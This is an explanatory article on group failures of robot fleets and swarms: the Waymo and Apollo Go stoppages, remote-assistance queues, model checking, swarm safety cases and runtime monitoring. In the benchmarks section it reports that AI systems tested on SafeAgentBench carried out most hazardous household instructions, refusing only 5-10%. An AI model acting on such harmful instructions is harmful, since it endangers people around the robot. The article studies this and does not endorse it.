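According to the ATSB, commanding the whole Melbourne fleet to return home would probably also have caused several collisions, because the drones would have converged on the launch area without being able to avoid one another. Yet the operator's manual listed that command among the ways to bring the swarm down quickly in an emergency, such as when a bird or another aircraft flew into the show. The Sydney pilots sent the rest of their fleet home after it had stopped, and Skymagic says those drones landed safely.

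## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Unlike a drone, a robotaxi in difficulty can stop where it is, which is usually the safest response for a single car. But twice within four months, so many robotaxis stopped at once that they obstructed city traffic. On 20 December 2025, driverless cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan.

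### Why one car stops and asks

A Waymo car treats a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the car is unsure whether it may go, it sends a question to a *remote assistant*, an employee who may be thousands of kilometres away, and waits for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action but does not take control, and the car then typically drives on. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi rides, that answers usually come promptly.

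This rule is sensible for one car because waiting delays the passenger by a few seconds, while a wrong guess about crossing traffic could kill someone. Signals also rarely go dark on an ordinary day, so one assistant can serve many cars.

A *minimal risk condition* is the engineering term for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot complete its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not has failed to reach this condition and should not count as fully able to drive itself.

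In the terms of the first section, the car's rule relies on the assumption that an assistant will answer soon. No car can ensure this by its own behaviour, because all the cars depend on the same group of assistants.

### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing, some traffic signals were dark from noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an assistant replied. At 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or recall them to depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

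The city's account is less favourable. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well, describes three cases from fire department records:

- At 2.20 pm, the first firefighters at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units through.
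- An ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the company at 5.28 pm and again at 5.55 pm. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Near another fire, a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called for its removal was still on hold at 5.53 pm, 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

The first case happened more than two hours before the surge in requests, so a shortage of assistants cannot explain every blocked emergency vehicle.

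Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Long calls were also common on ordinary days. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, which found that calls from the city's traffic management centre to Waymo had averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

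Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its rides. One likely reason is that the cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking place. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulatory conference in January, a Waymo representative declined to say how many stops there had been. The company released the figure three weeks later, and some accounts have since misread it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. In fact, 829 cars made over 1,500 stops, about two each.

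| Figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes that Waymo logged as needing outside help | Waymo |
| 63 | Cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand | SFCTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city, against 6 on the previous Saturday | SFMTA |

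The number of retrievals, 63, is consistent with Waymo's statement that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Neither number is a count of blocked roads, since Waymo notes that some stops had nothing to do with dark signals and that some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of the way. The city's figure is too low, because its staff put emergency work ahead of writing reports. SFMTA counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two.

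### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how long they waited. An example with made-up numbers can still show how a team of assistants that normally has time to spare can fall far behind.

Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each sends a help request once every 100 minutes, for a total of 8 requests a minute. If each request takes an assistant 3 minutes, 8 × 3 = 24 assistants are busy on average, and a team of 40 can easily handle the load.

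Suppose the traffic signals then go dark, and each car sends a request for help after 10 minutes of driving. The fleet would send 80 requests a minute, enough to occupy 240 assistants. The team of 40 can answer only about 13 a minute, so the backlog would at first grow by about 67 requests a minute.

Growth slows after that, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when about 133 cars are still driving, since together they produce no more than 13 requests a minute. The other 667 are stationary, with 40 being helped and 627 waiting for about 47 minutes each. More than 400 cars have already stopped ten minutes after the signals fail.

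In a test with one car at a dark junction, the car would ask for confirmation and quickly get an answer. A trial with 100 cars would also pass, since they would send 10 requests a minute and need only 30 assistants. The rule fails at 800 cars, even though each car and assistant works as before. Waymo's experience fits this pattern. The company introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and says they worked during smaller power cuts.

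Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to the local news site The Voice of San Francisco. Its whole fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, according to a Reuters article in the Cyprus Mail. If all 70 assistants were on duty at once, each would serve about 36 cars. SFCTA says Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to operating cars.

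### Cars that block other cars

In this example, cars affect one another only by taking up the assistants' time. On a street, a stopped car can also block the car behind it, which may then have to request help too.

Suppose that each request leads on average to 0.4 further requests from cars stuck behind the first, and each of those leads to 0.4 more, and so on. An ordinary day's 8 requests a minute then become 8/(1 − 0.4), or about 13.3, which is all that the 40 assistants can handle. If each request led on average to one or more further requests, the number would keep growing until few cars were left to get stuck. The average of 0.4 would also rise as answers slowed, because a car that waits longer blocks more traffic, and the extra requests would slow the answers further.

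The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If five robotaxis stand in a row, answering the fifth achieves nothing until the first has moved, and the fifth may have to send another request later. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco, and points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. He suspects that this is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. He also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

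Some evidence suggests that the cars got in one another's way. A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records involved several robotaxis, and Waymo lists yielding behind another stationary vehicle among the reasons for a stop. Nobody has published data showing how many stops happened this way.

Robotaxis can obstruct one another without a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) links to a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two of them appeared to have touched, and the third seemed to have stopped because it sensed the others. In a harmless example from 2024, Waymo cars manoeuvring in a San Francisco car park honked at one another through the night. Waymo had programmed each car to honk at any vehicle that reversed towards it, and most of the vehicles doing so in the car park were other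 Waymo cars.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan's traffic police began to receive calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at around 8.57 pm (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Some had stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out in heavy traffic, and local media said that a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis.

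The only official explanation is a preliminary police finding of "system failure". In July, the Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause in any detail. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) still found no public explanation.

There are unofficial explanations. FintecDaily repeats the account of a passenger who saw a driving system fault on the screen and said a support worker mentioned a "network fault". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping on the spot. This would explain why so many cars stopped on the same evening, and it agrees with what the passenger heard. But the commentary names no source for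 this, and other failures, such as a faulty software update, could look much the same from the street.

### A shared cause and a spreading one

The two events looked alike on video, but the cars probably got stuck for different reasons. A *common cause* is one event that affects many robots directly, such as the loss of a service they all use. In an interaction, one robot makes another's situation worse. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a robotaxi would still have become stuck if it had been the only one in the city that evening.

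If the Phoenix commentary is right, a car in Wuhan would have lost its connection and stopped even if it had been the only one operating. An engineer could have found this response by disconnecting one car on a test track. That test would not show how many cars would lose their connection at the same time, which depends on how Baidu built its cloud service.

A single car in San Francisco would probably have requested help at the dark junction, received an answer within seconds and driven on. The power cut was also a common cause, since it gave hundreds of cars the same difficulty. But the long waits arose because the cars shared the same assistants and together needed more of their time than was available.

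Robots can also interact after a common cause has stopped them. Once the Wuhan cars had stopped, they became obstacles for one another and for human drivers, and their passengers competed for the same support staff. According to the Phoenix commentary, neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help.

The distinction helps decide what to repair. A backup connection, or a car that can park itself without a connection, would address the suspected failure in Wuhan. Neither would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, where, by Waymo's account, the remote assistants were reachable but overloaded. A large earthquake could cause both problems at once. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, Waymo's cars could not have received remote assistance.

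### What the companies changed

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have an explanation for the dark signals. At the hearing, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. It told the hearing that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems.

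In the hypothetical queue, a message that removed nine out of ten questions would bring the load back to 8 a minute, which 24 assistants could handle. Without the message, the company would need 200 more assistants, who would have little to do on most days.

However, the message removes a safety check from hundreds of cars at once. Waymo had introduced that check because its cars sometimes had low confidence at dark signals, and they may still have low confidence when the message arrives. One car misjudging a junction may cause one crash, but if the message is wrong, or makes the cars drive with slightly too little caution, every car in the region makes the same mistake. Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful crossings is some reassurance, but it includes crossings that an assistant had approved.

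Little is known about Baidu's repairs. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April and resumed it in August in some outer districts, where, according to FintecDaily, the roads are simpler and traffic is lighter than in the centre. Limiting the area reduces the harm that stopped cars can do, but it doesn't show that Baidu has fixed the failure that stopped them.

### Rules in California and China

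San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because that power belongs to the state. AB 1777, a state law whose requirements apply from July 2026, covers *emergency geofencing*, in which first responders mark an area that robotaxis must avoid or leave. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law requires companies to respond within 30 seconds, and he contrasted this with the waits of around 50 minutes in December.

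A geofence helps only if the cars inside it can still move. On Grant Avenue, the city sent its first message to avoid the area 11 minutes before dispatchers called about the blocked street. If a car is waiting for an assistant, or is stuck behind one that is, an order to leave may only add another task to the assistants' queue.

The city therefore asked the Public Utilities Commission for broader rules that would require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them, test them in joint exercises and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. Two engineering professors interviewed by Reuters, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, also favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Fleet size matters because of the queue, so the same car can be harmless in a fleet of 100 but obstructive in a fleet of 800. Waymo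 told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the current proceeding needed to address.

China acted faster and more broadly. AsiaOne's *China orders safety checks on smart vehicle road tests after robotaxi incident* reports that on 14 April the industry ministry ordered local governments to inspect their own test programmes. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that regulators had stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add cars or expand to new cities. Regulators gradually resumed issuing licences after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

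The government announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 4 August that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The Phoenix commentary describes a clause in the June draft that requires a car to find a reasonable course of action with its own systems, rather than leave the problem to remote staff, when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

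Such a clause would apply to both cities, since a 47-minute wait for an assistant amounts to a failure of assistance. Its effect depends on what counts as reasonable. A car that stops in the middle of an elevated highway has also used its own systems to decide, and the Wuhan cars may have done exactly that. The clause needs something like Smith's minimum standard, so that stopping in a live lane does not count as a reasonable solution when the car could have reached the roadside.

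### Why crash rates measure something else

Waymo opened its testimony at the hearing by saying that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. This is the company's own claim, but if it is even roughly right, it is a strong argument for the cars, because such crashes kill and disable people every day, while citywide power cuts are rare.

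The statistic cannot show how the fleet behaves in a power cut, partly because it counts crashes and the harm that occurred was delay. It doesn't include a patient who waits 40 more minutes for an ambulance, or passengers on a bus stuck behind a stationary car. One vehicle from Muni, the city's public transport system, was delayed 41 minutes that way.

A crash rate averaged over many miles would also barely reflect a sharp rise in crashes on one evening. If each of the 829 cars drove 100 miles in the affected area, which is probably too many, they drove about 83,000 miles in total, less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million driverless miles that Waymo reports. Even if crashes had been ten times as frequent as usual on those miles, the overall rate would have risen by less than 1%.

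Weighing the two kinds of evidence requires knowing how long the stopped cars blocked traffic and whom they delayed. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked the streets.

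## Verifying a whole swarm before it is deployed

Waymo and Baidu discovered how their fleets could fail while running them on public roads. For much simpler robots, researchers have tried to find group failures before deployment by examining everything the group could do. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) did this in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* for the *alpha algorithm*, a simpler version of the rule that keeps together the radio swarm described in the section on partly broken robots. Under this algorithm, a robot drives forward, turns round if fewer than α others answer its radio calls, and turns in a random direction once enough answer again.

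The researchers used *model checking*, an automated search through every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. The search either confirms that a stated property holds in every possible run or returns a *counterexample*, a run that violates the property. Simulation, by contrast, covers only the runs that somebody tries.

### Two robots pass and three fail

The property required every robot to be connected "infinitely often". This is a liveness property because a robot may lose contact but must always regain it later.

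Dixon and colleagues kept the number of states finite by placing two or three robots on a small square grid, mostly between 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 squares. The grid wraps around, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot faces one of four directions and moves one square at a time. At first, each robot could detect others only in the eight squares around it, and α was 1.

The researchers also had to decide when each robot moves. If the robots took turns, even two robots could lose each other forever. The researchers attributed this to the model, which made a robot wait for the other to move before it could react. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so the researchers preferred a version in which all robots move at once. In that version, a swarm of two robots passed on every grid tested, but a swarm of three failed.

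In one counterexample, robots 1 and 2 drive north, one behind the other. Robot 3 starts beside them but faces south. After one step it is out of range, so it turns round and follows them. Since all three drive at the same speed, it stays two squares behind forever. The other two don't turn back, because each still has one neighbour, which is all that α = 1 requires. Every robot follows its rule, so no single robot's record would appear to contain an error.

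Neither a longer radio range nor raising α to 2 solved the problem. With α = 2, all three robots could end up driving north while none of them was in contact with both of the others.

The roboticist Julien Nembrini had already described this flaw, in which a swarm loses robots that are connected to the rest by a single link. The radio swarm uses his improved rule, with the threshold β. Model checking confirmed a known problem, and a separate simulation reproduced the failing runs. Dixon and colleagues also proved that a failure of this kind carries over to every larger grid if it doesn't depend on the wrap-around.

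The result still depends on the model. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, checked the same algorithm but left out simultaneous movement because it let two robots swap squares, which real robots cannot do. They used the turn-taking versions that Dixon's group considered unrealistic. The two teams disagree about which model fits the robots, and in a swarm of two, the choice of model determines whether the algorithm passes.

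### How the number of states grows

On a 7 × 7 grid, a robot has 49 possible positions, 4 directions and 2 modes of movement, which makes 392 states, or roughly 400. The states of a group multiply:

| Robots | Joint states at 400 per robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 64 million |
| 10 | about 10²⁶ |

The number of possible states grows so quickly as robots are added that a program examining a billion states a second would need about 3 billion years for ten robots. Computer scientists call this growth the *state explosion*. Most of Dixon and colleagues' checks with two robots took less than two minutes, but some with three took several hours.

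Symbolic model checkers can handle more states than programs that list them one by one, because they describe large sets of states with compact formulas. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, say they can handle around 10¹⁵ states and beyond. Six robots with 400 states each already have about 4 × 10¹⁵ combined states.

Antuña and colleagues used symmetry to shorten the check. A swarm heading north is in the same situation as one heading east if the robots have the same positions relative to one another. Describing every robot relative to one of them cut the time needed to check three robots on a 6 × 6 grid from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. It also let the researchers check three robots on a 16 × 16 grid, while the earlier method could handle only 8 × 8. But this removes only one robot's position and direction from the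 calculation, so it allows them to check only about one more robot.

A more drastic shortcut is to count how many robots are in each mode, such as searching or carrying, and ignore which robots they are. With six modes, a swarm of 100 robots then has about 97 million states instead of 6¹⁰⁰. However, the model no longer contains the robots' positions, so it can show that four robots are carrying something, but not that all four are in the same doorway.

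### Swarms of any size

A proof for n robots need not hold for n + 1, because another robot can make new situations possible. For example, a connected pair can leave a third robot behind, which cannot happen in a swarm of two. With four robots and α = 1, the property stops being useful, because the swarm can split into two pairs that never meet again. A model checker would still report success, since every robot keeps its partner. Failures don't always carry over to larger groups either. The infrared swarm in the section on partly broken robots needs at least five members to move towards its beacon, so checking only four would wrongly suggest that the rule never works.

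Engineers would like a program that takes the rule each robot follows and a property, and decides whether the property holds for swarms of every size. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can do this for all systems, even if each robot has only finitely many states.

No general method can decide whether a property holds for swarms of every size, because the robots can act as a computer. Suppose each robot stores one symbol, so that n robots can run any program that needs at most n symbols of memory, and one robot raises a flag if the program finishes. The property "no robot ever raises the flag" then holds for every n exactly when the program never finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program finishes, so none can decide whether this property holds for every n. It is still possible to decide the property for any single n,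 given enough time.

The result leaves room for methods that work on restricted classes of systems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio define one in which they can look for a *cutoff*, a number of robots that is enough to check. If the property holds for that number, it holds for any number. Their class has three main restrictions:

- All robots are copies of one template with a finite number of states.
- An action involves either one robot alone or all of them at once.
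- The property may not mention "the next step", because such properties can be used to count the robots, which makes the problem undecidable again.

These conditions exclude many of the groups in the earlier sections. If two robots exchange a message that the rest don't receive, the exchange is neither a solo action nor a joint one, and if half of a fleet runs last month's software, its robots aren't identical. But some models beyond toy examples do have cutoffs. Antuña and colleagues describe one such model of the alpha algorithm, different from their own, and accept that it can handle more robots than their method, though theirs can handle larger grids. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) reports that Kouvaros and Lomuscio have also worked out how many faulty robots an alpha swarm can tolerate.

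### What repeated trials can add

Engineers can avoid the state explosion by running the full swarm many times, in simulation or with real robots, and counting failures to estimate how often they occur. These trials can include realistic physics. The model checking of the alpha algorithm could not estimate a failure rate, since one bad run makes the verdict "false" whether such runs occur once in ten or once in a billion.

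If N independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%. If each run covers 200 s of work and the swarm will work 12 hours a day, each day is equivalent to 216 runs, and a 0.3% failure rate would mean a failure about every day and a half. To show that failures happen less than once a year, engineers would need about 237,000 clean runs. A fast simulator could produce them, but real robots would have to run day and night for 18 months.

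The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble real use. Random starting positions, for instance, would almost never produce the head-on deadlock that docking bays can cause. Testers also cannot tell from a finite run that a robot will never reconnect, so they have to require reconnection within a time limit instead of "eventually".

### Safety requirements for a cloakroom swarm

Researchers in Bristol have combined these methods for a swarm that would store and return coats at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, set out how its developers should build the safety case, the written argument that the swarm is safe enough to use. They adapted the process from existing guidance on machine learning. It has six stages:

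1. **Scope.** The developers describe the robots, the surroundings and the group behaviour they want, and identify hazards of the whole swarm, such as blocked paths. They trace how a fault in one robot could spread through its neighbours to the group.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits, for normal operation, for operation with some faults and for the worst acceptable case.
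3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must cover and what each robot can know. In the cloakroom, robots can exchange data only within 5 m.
4. **Behaviour.** They write a rule for the individual robot, or let a program evolve one, and test whether it produces the desired group behaviour.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method for each requirement. Simulated or physical trials suit a faulty wheel, whose physics is hard to model formally, while a probabilistic model suits the share of time that robots spend standing still.
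6. **Deployment.** They install the rule on real robots, record where reality may differ from the tests, and run trials in which somebody can shut down the entire swarm.

The developers return to earlier stages whenever they find a problem.

Many of the requirements could also apply to a robot working alone, such as staying below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest. Others apply only to the group. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary (not having moved for 10 s) outside the delivery area at any time. All the robots together may come within 2 m of a person at most 10 times in 1,000 s. At most five robots may request help from a trained member of staff at once, a limit that addresses the kind of overload Waymo experienced in San Francisco.

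Specifying such a limit does not give the robots a way to obey it. A sixth robot that needs help would have to know that five others are already asking, and some of them may be more than 5 m away. AERoS leaves developers to find a rule for the individual robot that keeps the group within the limit. Abeywickrama and Wilson acknowledge that they have not yet published a worked example of the whole process.

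### One cloakroom, four kinds of evidence

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom task with five robots in an arena 3.7 m square. The robots wandered at random until they found one of three carriers, then wandered until they reached a delivery strip along one wall. A fire exit was in the opposite corner. No robot was allowed in a red zone in front of the exit, and at most one was allowed in an amber zone around it.

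The researchers compared a simple simulation, a detailed simulation with realistic physics, a formal model and real robots. The formal model used the counting shortcut described above and averaged data from the two simulations. The researchers then checked about 55 properties with PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

All four showed robots in the red zone, but the time robots spent there differed widely. Each trial lasted 200 s. The formal model produced a counterexample in which a robot entered the zone after about 11 s.

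| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Robot in the red zone | about 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | – | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | – | 31 s | 80 s |

(The 14 s comes from the formal model of the simple simulation, in which 14 of 200 states had a robot in the red zone.)

The robots spent longer near the exit as the tests became more realistic. The detailed simulation and the real robots differed most on the requirement that involves several robots at once, where the real figure was four times as high. Some of this difference may be chance, because there were only five real trials and the robots move at random. The cameras also lost sight of the robots 10% to 21% of the time, for instance when the robots were under a carrier. Still, a team relying on the detailed simulation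 would have considerably underestimated how often robots crowd the exit.

Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that agreement between the methods increases confidence in the result. Agreement with the real robots does, although they ran the same code as the detailed simulation. Agreement with the formal model adds less, because the model contains what the simulations recorded. It allows an exhaustive search of that data, but it cannot reveal a behaviour that never occurred in the simulations.

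The red-zone failure can also be explained without interaction. The zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots wandered independently and evenly over the whole arena, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 s per trial. The measured 73 s is somewhat lower, perhaps because the robots start at the far side. A test with one robot would have exposed the problem, since its rule includes nothing about the exit. The researchers suggest a repair that is also local, a radio beacon at the door that signals each robot to stay away. If every robot obeys, the group meets the requirement.

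The amber rule is harder to satisfy. A single robot may enter the zone, so whether a second one may follow depends on where the first one is.

In the simple simulation, interaction also led the robots to spend more time avoiding things than searching, collecting and delivering. The researchers warn that this could lead to *livelock*, in which robots keep moving but make no progress. They plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

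Five robots are also too few to test some of the requirements properly. The density rule requires that fewer than 10% of the robots stop for more than 10 s outside the delivery area, so in a swarm of five, a single stopped robot breaks it. In a swarm of 100, nine robots could stop at once without breaking the rule, even if all nine were standing in front of the exit.

### Looking for group hazards on paper

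A test can only check for hazards that somebody has thought of. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, therefore proposed ten questions that engineers should be able to answer satisfactorily before a swarm leaves the laboratory. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, reproduce them. In shortened form, they are:

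1. Is this an ethical use of a swarm?
2. Does it comply with the law where it will operate?
3. Can somebody analyse its failures afterwards?
4. Can users intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour?
5. Can individual robots physically harm people, animals or the environment?
6. Can the behaviour of the whole swarm do so?
7. Can the behaviour of individual robots make operation unsafe?
8. Can a failure of the group behaviour make operation unsafe?
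9. Can attackers hack individual robots?
10. Can attackers subvert the behaviour of the swarm?

Questions 5 to 10 cover each danger twice, once for the individual robot and once for the group. An engineer who has checked every robot can answer the robot questions (5, 7 and 9) and still know little about the group questions (6, 8 and 10). The checklist doesn't provide a method for answering the group questions.

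Winfield and colleagues add a structured risk assessment. A team of engineers and other affected people assesses the single robot first and then the swarm. In their example of small courier robots in a city, the team identifies a swarm-level hazard: robots could gather on a road or at a hospital entrance. They rate the risk of collisions and obstructions as medium and recommend a control rule that keeps the robots from clustering. They stress that the assessment is subjective and succeeds only if the team thinks imaginatively about what could go wrong.

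*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, makes the search more systematic. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, occurs in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, they look for what could cause each dangerous case.

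In the cloakroom, one hazard is a blocked exit, and one control action that can cause it is "turn away from a neighbour". A robot might do this in the wrong situation, so that the turn takes it into the exit zone. It might also do it for too long, if two robots in front of the exit keep dodging each other. Winfield and Nembrini's failure mode analysis of their radio swarm could miss both cases, because it starts from component faults and neither case requires one.

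STPA needs some adjustment for a leaderless group. Its diagrams usually show controllers above the things they control, whereas in a swarm each robot controls itself and is an obstacle to the others. Analysts must also draw connections between the robots and consider several robots taking the same action at once. STPA can then identify dangerous combinations of actions, but it doesn't calculate how likely they are.

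### Standards for one machine

Most robot safety standards apply to individual machines. Abeywickrama and Wilson reviewed ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 for industrial robots, and ISO 13482 and ISO 23482 for service robots, and concluded that none covers swarm-level safety. Their review predates the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. They also examined newer guidance for autonomous systems, including UL 4600, and found none aimed at robot swarms.

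Feng and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate from a robot. These limits protect a person during each contact, but five slow robots could all comply with them and still surround someone who needs to leave the building.

British Standard BS 8611, revised in 2023, guides designers through 20 ethical hazards, including social and environmental ones. Winfield and colleagues consider its process as suitable for swarms as for single robots, as long as the team applies it to both the individual robots and the whole swarm. However, the standard only explains how to assess risks and doesn't set a safety threshold that a swarm must meet.

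Group standards are lacking partly because few swarms are in use. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployments when they wrote their paper, so committees had no accident records from which to derive requirements. This doesn't excuse the lack of group standards for robotaxis and drone shows, which already operate in large groups.

### Few tests with several robots

Recent surveys of *embodied AI*, meaning AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body, suggest that safety research also concentrates on single robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks for these systems mostly use household simulators. One such benchmark, SafeAgentBench, has 750 household tasks, of which 450 are hazardous, and the systems tested refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. These low refusal rates raise concerns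 about each robot's judgement, but even robots that refuse every dangerous instruction can still block or collide with each other in a doorway.

Reviews of the field also tend to focus on single robots or agents. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort work from more than 500 papers by the abilities of one agent, from perception to planning and action, and their interaction category mainly covers interaction between people and robots. They also warn that simulators are only a partial solution, because safety guarantees obtained in them often fail to transfer to the real world. In *SoK*, a review of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the "embodied system" layer as the internal workings of a standalone robot. Only one of the 17 earlier reviews they compare is about multi-robot systems.

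Feng and colleagues call for safety analysis to cover fleets as well as single agents. The cloakroom results suggest that this analysis will need both real and simulated robots, since the two differed most when several robots were near the exit at once.

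## Monitoring a property that no robot can observe alone

Tests before deployment cannot cover every situation a swarm will meet, so engineers can also check the group while it works. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the robots' reports against a stated property as they arrive. A monitor for a local property can run on the robot itself, but one for a group property depends on reports that may arrive late or not at all.

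*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Four robots on a reconnaissance mission each transmit 300 bytes. The limit for one robot is 500 bytes, so no robot's own monitor detects a violation. But the group also has a limit of 900 bytes, because radio signals make it easier to detect, and the robots exceed that limit by sending 1,200 bytes together.

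| Robots sharing 1,200 bytes | Bytes each | Local limit of 500 | Group budget of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | exceeded | exceeded |
| 3 | 400 | met | exceeded |
| 4 | 300 | met | exceeded |
| 6 | 200 | met | exceeded |

Engineers could avoid a group monitor by dividing the budget in advance. If each of four robots were limited to 225 bytes, their total could never exceed 900. But a robot with 400 bytes to send would have to wait even when the others were sending nothing, and the limit would have to fall whenever another robot joined.

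### Three levels and a two-part verdict

Kekatos and colleagues instead use monitors at three levels:

- Each robot's own monitor checks local rules, such as its transmission limit and the areas it may enter.
- A coordinator for each squad of nearby robots checks rules about that squad, such as how many of its members may be in a zone at once.
- A mission monitor, which runs on a single computer, checks rules about the whole group, such as the transmission budget.

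The mission monitor reports "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and grades how complete the evidence is. If the evidence has gaps, "no violation" becomes "unknown".

Suppose only three of the four reports arrive. They add up to 900 bytes, which is within the budget, so a simpler monitor would report that all is clear. The two-part verdict is "unknown", because the fourth robot may have sent enough to exceed the budget. Missing reports do not weaken a finding of "violation". If the three robots had sent 400 bytes each, the group would already be over budget, and a fourth report could only raise the total.

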